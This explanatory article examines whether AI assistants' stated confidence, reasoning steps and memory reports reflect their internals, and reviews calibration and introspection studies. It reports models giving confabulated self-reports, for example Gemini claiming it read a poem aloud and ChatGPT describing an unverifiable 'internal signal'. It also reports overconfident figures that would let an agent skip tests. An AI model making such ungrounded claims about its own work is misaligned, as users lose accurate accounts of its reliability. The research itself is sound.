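# How AI assistants should answer demands for confidence, reasoning and memory reports they cannot ground

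## What users ask a model to report, and what the model can consult

Many people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how sure they are, how they got to an answer, or what they remember about the person asking. A *self-report* is a statement by a model about its own confidence, reasoning, memory or other internal state. Assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce plausible text piece by piece, so they can always write a self-report. The text can be just as fluent when it has no connection to the state it describes.

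Suppose a user has saved this instruction in an assistant's settings: "after every answer give your confidence as a percentage, the actual steps you took, and anything you remember from earlier talks". The user then asks when the University of Tartu, in Estonia, was founded. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden founded it in 1632, but it closed in 1710 and reopened only in 1802, so a careless answer could give the later year. The assistant correctly answers 1632. Following the instruction, it adds that it is 95% confident, that it recalled the university's history and checked the date against it, and that it remembers no earlier talk about Estonia. The user can look up the founding year in a minute, but the other three statements are much harder to check.

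The saved text is a *standing instruction*, a request that the user sets once and that applies to every later answer. According to *Set custom instructions*, a help page from the French AI company Mistral, the product gives the model this text with every new task, along with the user's prompt and any attached files. Developers who build on a model use a *system prompt* for the same purpose. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this as text that the system silently places before whatever the user types.

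### Instructions in circulation

The Tartu user is fictional, but people publish similar instructions for others to copy. *Follow-up Question Instruction*, a rule for coding assistants, is among the strictest. It forbids any change until the assistant has "97% confidence that you know what to build". It also requires a confidence percentage "at every exchange (question or proposal)" and treats a proposal without one as a violation. Its sample of a correct reply opens with "Confidence: 92%" and asks the user to clarify some points. The rule doesn't explain how the assistant should arrive at 92%, or how it could tell when it had reached 97%.

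*Spec Driven Workflow v1*, an instruction file for coding agents, has the agent score its confidence from 0 to 100% based on the clarity of the requirements and the complexity and scope of the problem. If the score is above 85%, the agent skips the proof-of-concept steps, so a score inflated past that threshold removes a test.

Ordinary chat users write such rules too. *Tip*, a short forum post, recommends telling ChatGPT to end each reply with "Confidence: X%" and to explain briefly any figure below 80%. The poster then asked ChatGPT whether its percentages were calibrated, meaning whether it is right 80% of the time when it gives 80%. ChatGPT replied that they were not calibrated in that strict sense, and called the percentage "a heuristic internal signal". Two questions later it denied having a real-time "internal monitor" for its own overconfidence. It gave each of its three replies a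 confidence of about 90%. The remarks about a signal and a monitor both describe ChatGPT's internals, and the poster could not check either from the chat.

Some prompts make similar demands about reasoning. *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* (mysticaltech, 2024) tells the model to think step by step and to "communicate to the user which steps you took". A prompt in Cleveland State University's *Turning AI into your prompt Engineer* requires an "internal fact-checking procedure" before the answer, and a fixed reply about insufficient data if confidence is below 90%.

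As for memory, Archestra's *Model Context Protocol Servers* includes a sample prompt for a tool that saves notes about the user between chats. The prompt has the assistant open every chat with the word "Remembering..." and fetch those notes. Willison's *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”* reproduces a one-off request for people moving to another service. The user tells the assistant to "List every memory you have stored about me", along with anything it has learned from past conversations.

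Whether a model can meet any of these demands truthfully depends on what information it can consult, and identifying that information requires a rough understanding of how the model produces an answer.

### How the model arrives at 1632

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*. According to OpenAI, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. The network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters (weights and a related kind of number), according to Jurafsky and Martin.

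The network processes the question's tokens through a series of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to compute a long list of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A new prompt changes the activations but not the weights. From the last activations, the network computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

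A function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the reply so far reads "The founding year is", that each year is a single token, and that only three years are in the running: 1632, 1802, and 1690, when the university reopened after an earlier closure. With invented logits the arithmetic goes like this:

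| Next token | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1632 | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.87 |
| 1802 | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.11 |
| 1690 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.02 |

The exponentials add up to 62.78, and 54.60 divided by 62.78 is 0.87. The program then picks a token, usually by *sampling*, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The user would therefore see 1632 in about 87 runs out of 100 and a wrong year in the other 13.

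A setting called *temperature* changes these probabilities. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. With the same logits, the probability of 1632 rises to 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.66 at a temperature of 2.

Even in this toy case, "the probability the network gave to 1632" could be any of several numbers. For a whole answer, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines the probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and a wordier statement of the same fact will usually get a lower figure. Researchers often correct for length, which brings the ten-token answer back to 0.95. All these figures measure how likely the text is, not how likely it is that Gustavus Adolphus founded the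 university in 1632. A wrong year can be likely text if enough of the training material repeats it.

Once the program has picked "1632", it appends the token to the text and runs the network again for the next one, repeating until the reply ends. It produces the confidence line the same way. After "Confidence:", the network assigns probabilities to tokens such as "95", "90" and "87", just as it did to the years. No step in this loop copies the earlier 0.87 into the reply.

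A connection is still possible, because the transformer, the usual network design, lets later steps draw on activations from earlier ones. Some trace of how close the choice between 1632 and 1802 was could therefore in principle reach the confidence line. Finding out whether it does, and how reliably, takes experiments.

### What reaches the model as text

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the *context window* as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. The page compares the window to a working memory and contrasts it with the training data. For the Tartu question, the window holds the system prompt, the standing instruction, the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written. It may also hold files, search results, or notes from earlier chats that the product has retrieved.

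Companies can also put facts about the model's own operation in its context. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the software adds a line after each tool call giving the number of tokens used and remaining. If one of these models then reports that it has 165,000 tokens left, it is repeating a figure from its context and does not need to sense its own remaining capacity.

A model can also lose access to text it wrote earlier. According to the same documentation, which covers models up to the Claude 4.6 generation, the software strips earlier "thinking" (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) from later turns. If the Tartu user waits until the next message to ask for the steps, the reasoning text for the first answer may already be gone.

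A model does not receive its weights, activations, logits or probabilities as text. It also has no direct access to its current temperature setting, as *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) points out. A provider can return token probabilities, but they go to the developer's program. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer has to switch reasoning off to request them from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not supply them for reasoning output. Some newer models do not seem to return them to anyone. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A developer who has the figures could paste them into the conversation, and the model could then repeat them just as it repeats a token count. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note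 that the person in the chat normally sees only the generated text.

Unless a search has supplied it, the fact about Tartu is not in the context either. The model holds it in its weights, and Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls such knowledge *parametric memory*. The model can produce "1632" from the weights, but they contain no entry it can look up and no record of which page in the training data the year came from.

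### Grounded reports and confabulations

A model's self-report can be accurate even when the state it describes had no effect on the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The model may say this because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore requires a self-report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different.

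Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, make the same distinction between accuracy, which they call faithfulness, and grounding. Their experiments show why the distinction is needed. The researchers had models make choices for fictitious characters and then describe the preferences behind those choices. All but the smallest model described these preferences better than chance before any training on them. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions, which would make the two agree even if neither influenced the other.

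A *grounded report* is a self-report that is accurate because it causally depends on the state it describes. A *confabulation* is a plausible self-report that a model produces without access to the state it describes and without intent to deceive.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and in the last one Gemini claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. The training data contain many accounts by people of how they write, and the best explanation is that the model produced another text of that type. The sentence in the Tartu reply about checking the date against the university's history sounds similar. If no search ran and no reasoning text contains a check, the sentence probably describes what a careful person would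 have done.

Researchers disagree about which causal routes should count as introspection. In another of Comșa and Shanahan's examples, Gemini correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent responses that its temperature was low. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature setting affected the responses, which in turn affected the report. It would fail Lindsey's criteria, which require the influence to run inside the network and not through the model's own output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) instead requires privileged access, meaning that the model should be better at reporting its own state than at reporting that of other models. Comșa and Shanahan's looser standard is enough for many practical purposes. For example, a report on a note in the context is grounded through text, which serves the user just as well.

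### Claims about the answer and claims about internals

"This answer is probably right" is a claim about the world, in this case about the year a Swedish king founded a university. The year is right or wrong however the network produced it, and the label is useful if most answers that carry it are right. Giving the label doesn't require introspection. Someone who had never looked inside the network but knew that it gets the founding years of old universities right 19 times out of 20 could usefully write "95%" under the answer.

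"My network computed 87%" is a claim about one number in one of the model's internal computations. In the toy example, it would be true at a temperature of 1 and false at 0.5. Without a link from that computation to the sentence, the sentence could be right only by luck. Even if the 87% were grounded, the user would learn only how likely a token was.

Real instructions often mix the two. *Stop Trusting Your AI Blindly*, a blog post with a confidence rule to paste into any assistant, ties the score mainly to evidence. For a high score, 85% or more, the model must have read the source, run the command or checked the documentation. The weakest part of an answer sets the score for the whole, and the model must give a one-line reason. The user can verify much of this from the chat record. But the rule also accepts "well-established domain knowledge", which is the only basis the Tartu answer could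 have for a high score without a search tool. The user would then have to take the model's word for it. The blogger concedes that the rule asks a model "to assess its own epistemic state", and that this is hard.

Of the three reports that the Tartu instruction demands, the confidence report is the easiest to read as a claim about the answer. The user presumably wants to know how far to trust 1632, and a percentage can help with that if it tracks accuracy, however it was produced. The percentage becomes a claim about the model's internals when the assistant explains it as an "internal signal" or as a reading of its own probabilities.

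The word "actual" makes a demand for "the actual steps you took" a question about the model's internals. An assistant can easily answer a different question instead. It can justify its answer by writing that Gustavus Adolphus founded the university in 1632 and that 1802 was a reopening, which the user can check against any history of the university. Or it can list the searches it ran, if the record of them is still in its context. Neither response explains how the network came to rank 1632 above 1802.

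Whether a model can ground a report about memory depends largely on where the remembered information is. If the product has retrieved a note from an earlier chat, the model can quote it. If the model says "I remember no earlier talk about Estonia", it may be wrong, because the product may have stored a note without retrieving it, and the model's context would look the same as if no note existed. If the model says it remembers reading about Tartu during training, it is making a claim about its own past with no text to consult.

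## Experiments comparing stated confidence with token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers can test a figure such as the "95%" in the Tartu reply without knowing how the model produced it. They ask a model many questions with known answers, collect a confidence figure for each, and check the figures against whether the model answered correctly. They also compare the written figure with three other signals to find out whether it is the best one available.

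### Four confidence signals

*Stated confidence* is the number the model writes. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, either together or in two separate messages. Most standing instructions about confidence ask for both together.

*Token probability* comes from the network's output probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, researchers usually take the length-normalised form, which is the correction that brought the ten-token answer back from 0.60 to 0.95:

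p(answer) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

On a multiple-choice test, a researcher can get a confidence score from a single token by reading the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaling them to add up to 1.

To measure *P(True)*, the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". Different spellings of "True" are separate tokens, so the software in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several variants, such as those with different capitalization or a leading space.

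*Sampling agreement*, which papers call self-consistency, requires no access to probabilities. The researcher asks the same question K times and counts the matching answers:

agreement = (runs that give the most common answer) / K

If 1632 comes up in nine runs out of ten, the agreement is 0.9. In the toy example, where the answer was a single token, agreement over many runs would approach the token probability of 0.87. The two differ with real answers because "1632" and "It was founded in 1632" count as the same answer when measuring agreement, and because a model that reasons first can reason differently in each run.

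### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A confidence score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. In each bin b, which holds n_b answers, the researcher compares the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then averages the differences:

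ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The *Brier score* works answer by answer. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For both measures, lower is better. Discrimination has its own measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

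AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The table gives the three scores for three ways of marking those answers.

| Confidence marks | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the right answers, 80% on the wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 |

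Marking every answer 70% eliminates the calibration error, but the user still doesn't know which 30 answers to check. The marks in the last row are the worst calibrated of the three, yet a user who had learned that answers marked 80% are wrong could find every mistake.

A developer can fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, for example by turning every 90% into 70%. Rescaling doesn't change the AUROC if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it also improves when a model gets more questions right, so it is poor for comparing the calibration of models with different accuracy.

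### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. They also found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Most of the evidence from that period came from models that had not yet been trained for chat. Tian and colleagues later showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains assistants by rewarding answers people prefer, generally made the probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated.

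Tian and colleagues reported that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-4's stated figures had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, against 0.078 for the probabilities. By contrast, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated figures mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, while accuracy was much lower. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how well the answers agreed made it easier to predict which answers would be wrong.

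The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues could not read token probabilities from the closed models, so they asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's probability. This share measures sampling agreement, the same signal that performed well in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

Stated confidence was better calibrated in their paper. They also measured how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped, and GPT-4's two signals scored similarly on that measure. On TriviaQA, stated confidence scored 0.937 and agreement between repeated answers scored 0.950. On a set of science questions, the scores were 0.843 and 0.820. Xiong and colleagues also used different tasks, including arithmetic and professional law, where repeated answers can diverge in more ways than on a trivia question.

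### The same answers scored in different contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that whether stated confidence or token probability performs better can change even when the answers stay the same. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. Each model answered each question once and stated its confidence. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed, and measured the token probability of that answer after different prompts. These included the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability, and the bare question followed by "Answer:".

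| Signal, averaged over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence was clearly better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. The average ECE of the token probabilities hardly changed, because large changes in individual combinations cancelled out. The difference in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.287 on average, about as much as its original size of 0.304. On each measure, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than the statistical uncertainty.

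The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. Most of the increase came from asking for a short answer, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence. This makes "1632" an unlikely way to begin, even if the training data strongly support that year. Token probability therefore depends on the prompt, so it can't serve as a fixed internal value for checking a stated confidence, and a claim such as "my network computed 87%" is incomplete without the prompt.

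Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Xiong and colleagues had argued for it on the grounds that it concerns an answer's meaning, not its wording. Kim and Kang tested this by supplying answers and asking the models only for the probability that each was correct. On TriviaQA, the models rated the standard form of a correct answer 11 percentage points higher than another accepted form. Across the question sets, they rated a correct answer only about 6 points higher than a plausible wrong one. They rated the wrong answer higher in 22% of these pairs and gave both answers the same probability in 46%.

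The experiment covers short English answers that open models gave without reasoning first. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift. Token probability discriminated best when read under the prompt that produced the answer, so anyone who wants to use it should read it there. But it was too high under that prompt in all 20 combinations, so it would need rescaling.

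### A test in 16 African languages

The language of the question matters too. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into languages such as Ewe, Lingala and Wolof. It used one prompt to measure the token probabilities of the option letters and another to ask for an answer with a stated confidence.

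In the African languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two errors were about equal. The models chose the same option under both prompts only 73% of the time, but the difference remained when Grimbly looked only at the questions where the choices matched. The difference was small on a second African-language test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

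Neither signal separated right answers from wrong ones well in the African languages. AUROC fell from 0.82 in English to 0.60 for token probability, and from 0.71 to 0.54 for stated confidence. Language may not be the whole cause, because the models got only half as many questions right as in English, and their confidence also discriminated poorly on the hardest English questions. Most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, but the models still did worse on the translated versions.

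Rescaling cut the ECE of token probability from 0.43 to about 0.05 but improved little else. Grimbly also measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer, taking the most confident first, without making errors more often than in English. The share was about 7.5% with or without rescaling. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have raised it to about half. A user who writes in Wolof thus gets little help from a confidence line, even from a model with good English results.

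### Stated numbers near the ceiling

Discrimination is often poor simply because the model writes nearly the same number every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt was as plain as those users put in their settings, asking for an answer and then a confidence percentage from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated 95% or more on 91.7% of the questions, and two never went below 50%. The seven models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly, and the AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.527 and 0.683.

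A scale in words did not help. When Cacioli asked the models to pick from ten classes between "No chance" and "Almost certain", with no explanation, five of the seven got fewer than 5% of the questions right. This particular prompt may be the cause, since one model still got 65% of its readable answers right.

Cacioli also tested whether token probability could predict the stated confidence number, and it explained almost none of the variation. Because the stated numbers varied so little, this is only weak evidence that they are not derived from the network's probabilities. Settling the question requires experiments that alter the network's internal states.

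The ceiling effect appears with more than one prompt and also in reasoning models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three small open reasoning models, fewer than 5% of responses carried a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also clustered at the top of the scale. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) covers a wider range of 33 models, and the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions.

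The last of these studies also shows that small differences near the top of the scale can carry information. It classifies a model's confidence as invalid if, for example, nearly all the answers fall on the same side of a cut-off. With the cut-off at 50, 24 of the 33 models failed, but with it between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 passed. If a model passes only with the higher cut-off, its usual figure may be 97%, and 90% may mean that the answer is doubtful. People don't read percentages that way.

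This makes fixed thresholds in standing instructions risky. These models would rarely give the explanation that the forum tip requires for any figure below 80%. The coding workflow that skips its proof of concept when stated confidence is above 85% would skip it almost every time.

### Frontier models in 2026

Larger and newer models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some required spatial reasoning or exact calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

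Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was right more often when it stated higher confidence, so the ceiling effect is not inevitable. The prompt may have helped by explaining that 25 stood for a random guess, which ordinary standing instructions don't do.

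Results are less favourable for work with documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six flagship models answer 41 questions about invented financial files, three times each. When the models received only the files they needed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of 98.5, but 82.9% of its 123 answers were right. It rated every answer 90 or more, so flagging answers rated below 90 would have caught none of its errors.

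Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of the scale on the same task. It gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 95% of these were right. Of the 20 answers it marked between 80 and 89, only 65% were right, so slightly lower confidence was some indication that an answer was more likely to be wrong.

Sánchez works for a company in this field, and the test is small. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million", so the true accuracy was probably higher and the overconfidence smaller. In a harder version that mixed the relevant files with many irrelevant ones, the models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. That share fell to about 50% after a provisional regrading.

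Forecasts about hard tasks can be much less accurate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. Removing conjectures that were already solved or badly stated left 87.

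The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine of the 87 conjectures (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use such forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success.

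The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of which shared a method of proof. The model was also predicting its success before starting work rather than judging a finished answer. Still, the result shows how a confidence report can be badly wrong as a percentage but useful as a ranking.

### How repeated answers compare

These studies of frontier models tested only stated confidence. Direct comparisons with other signals mostly use open or older models. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, using three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they ran a model several times on the same question, they averaged the confidence stated in the runs that gave the most common answer. They also tested a simple average of stated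 confidence and agreement. The table gives the AUROC.

| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Sampling agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Stated confidence did better than agreement on average, and two runs with both signals beat eight runs with either one alone. Agreement was the better signal on law questions and competition mathematics. On history questions, such as the Tartu example, stated confidence from a single run had an AUROC of only 0.636.

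Agreement between repeated answers doesn't indicate correctness when a model makes the same mistake in every run. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected, with 50 runs per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate, so the larger model's extra agreement was not a sign of greater accuracy.

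Ding found that step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4.1 mini's error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from a bias toward certain option positions. In the Tartu case, ten runs could all give 1802 if that date were common enough in the training data.

Some published figures for agreement are much higher than this because of how they define it. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a score based on ten samples from the small model Gemma 3 4B has an AUROC of 0.999, against 0.554 for stated confidence. That score counts how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key, and a user who had the key would not need a confidence score. The spread of probability over the first token of the answer is a more useful comparison. Its AUROC was 0.701, so the network's output held information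 that was missing from the stated confidence.

P(True) has had mixed results since 2022. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, it was somewhat better calibrated than length-normalised token probability for a small reasoning model on school science questions, with an ECE of 0.320 against 0.383 under one prompt. On questions about tables, it was little better than chance. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507 and stated confidence scored 0.812. Asking a model to check its answer in a second step can therefore lose information that its stated confidence contained.

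A signal can have a good AUROC without detecting mistakes. Most studies pool answers to many questions, so a signal can score well by being lower on hard questions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) instead compares right and wrong answers to the same question. On this comparison, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.72 across 20 combinations of models and tests, and was often near 0.5. From a low figure, the user may therefore learn that questions of this kind are hard, which is useful, but not whether this particular answer is wrong.

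### What token probability leaves out

A false sentence can have a high token probability. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits well after the one before. When a true claim can be worded in many ways, its probability is split among them, so each wording looks unlikely.

In a long answer, length normalisation can hide a doubtful detail. If each of a reply's 200 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the normalised score is 0.95. Replacing one of those tokens with a doubtful date that has a probability of 0.05 lowers the score only to 0.94, even though the date may be the one thing the user wanted to know. It is also unclear what a single figure should mean for a reply with nine correct claims and one wrong one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider defining confidence and correctness for such open-ended text an unsolved research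 problem.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when the model reasons before answering. If the reasoning text ends with "so the university opened in 1632", the final answer only has to repeat the year, and its token probability will usually be close to 1. Any uncertainty arose earlier, when the model settled on one date. Researchers can instead average a certainty score over the entire reasoning text. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), four such scores were better at ranking different questions than at separating right from wrong answers to one question, in all 60 combinations of model, test and score. These scores, too, seem to reflect how hard the question is more than whether the answer is right.

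Sampling agreement avoids some of these problems, because it compares the final answers given after the reasoning and can ignore differences in wording. It still requires a way to decide which answers count as the same, and Tian and colleagues used a second language model for this. The decision is easy when the answer is a year, but two essays on the history of Tartu will never match.

Most users never see token probabilities, so the merits of that measure make little practical difference to them. They also can't easily look up how far to trust the confidence a model states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any, although OpenAI had published such results for GPT-4.

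Of the three alternatives to stated confidence, an ordinary user can measure only sampling agreement. The Tartu user can ask the same question in ten new chats and count how often each year appears. The assistant cannot do this within a single reply unless the product reruns the question in the background. If the assistant writes "I would say 1632 nine times out of ten" without those runs, the figure is just another stated confidence.

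## Tests of whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

An outsider or another model that knows how often the assistant is right could write "95%" under the Tartu answer. A user who asks for a readout of the assistant's internal state wants information that an outsider could not supply. Several research groups have tested whether models can provide such information, usually by having a second model make the same prediction for comparison.

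### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan's temperature example showed that they count an accurate self-report as introspective even if the internal state influenced it only through visible text. This view fits philosophical accounts in which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes the temperature of a sleeping person with a fever and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report the fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. The paper excludes such cases by requiring *privileged access*, which means the model must learn about its internal state through a process more reliable than any that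 a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, hardly any report could qualify, because someone with a copy of an open model can compute every activation exactly.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They think the model must also represent its own state, not merely react to it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable, and it would use information that the text doesn't contain, but it would not monitor anything in their sense.

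Most users don't need this extra requirement, since such a rule would still give them correct reports. Privileged access matters more to them because it determines whether asking the model is better than asking someone else.

In one test, a researcher asks model A to predict something about itself, asks model B to predict the same thing about A from the same text, and compares their accuracy. If A does no better, its report probably contains only what B could infer. If A does better, it may have privileged access to itself, but B may also be a weaker or very different model, so the result depends heavily on the choice of B.

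### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be. They *fine-tuned* each model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while the other model predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%.

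The researchers also changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have kept predicting the old answers.

One possible mechanism is *self-simulation*, in which the model computes part of what it would do with the hypothetical prompt and uses the result to determine the requested property. In a forum discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers accepted this as a possible explanation and denied claiming any sophisticated self-awareness. The researcher also noted that it is easy to find tasks on which models have no advantage in predicting themselves. For example, long outputs were difficult, and self-prediction didn't help with sycophancy,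 the tendency to agree with the user.

Self-simulation would help with some questions but not others. A model that can simulate its own answer could tell the Tartu user that it would say 1632 if asked again, but the simulation would not reveal what made it say 1632.

A model may not need fine-tuning to know itself better than an observer does. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview without training them for the task. For example, a model had to name the fourth word of a reply before writing it, or work out which of five similar questions had produced a given reply. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Accuracy was modest, with a best score of 60.4% for naming a word.

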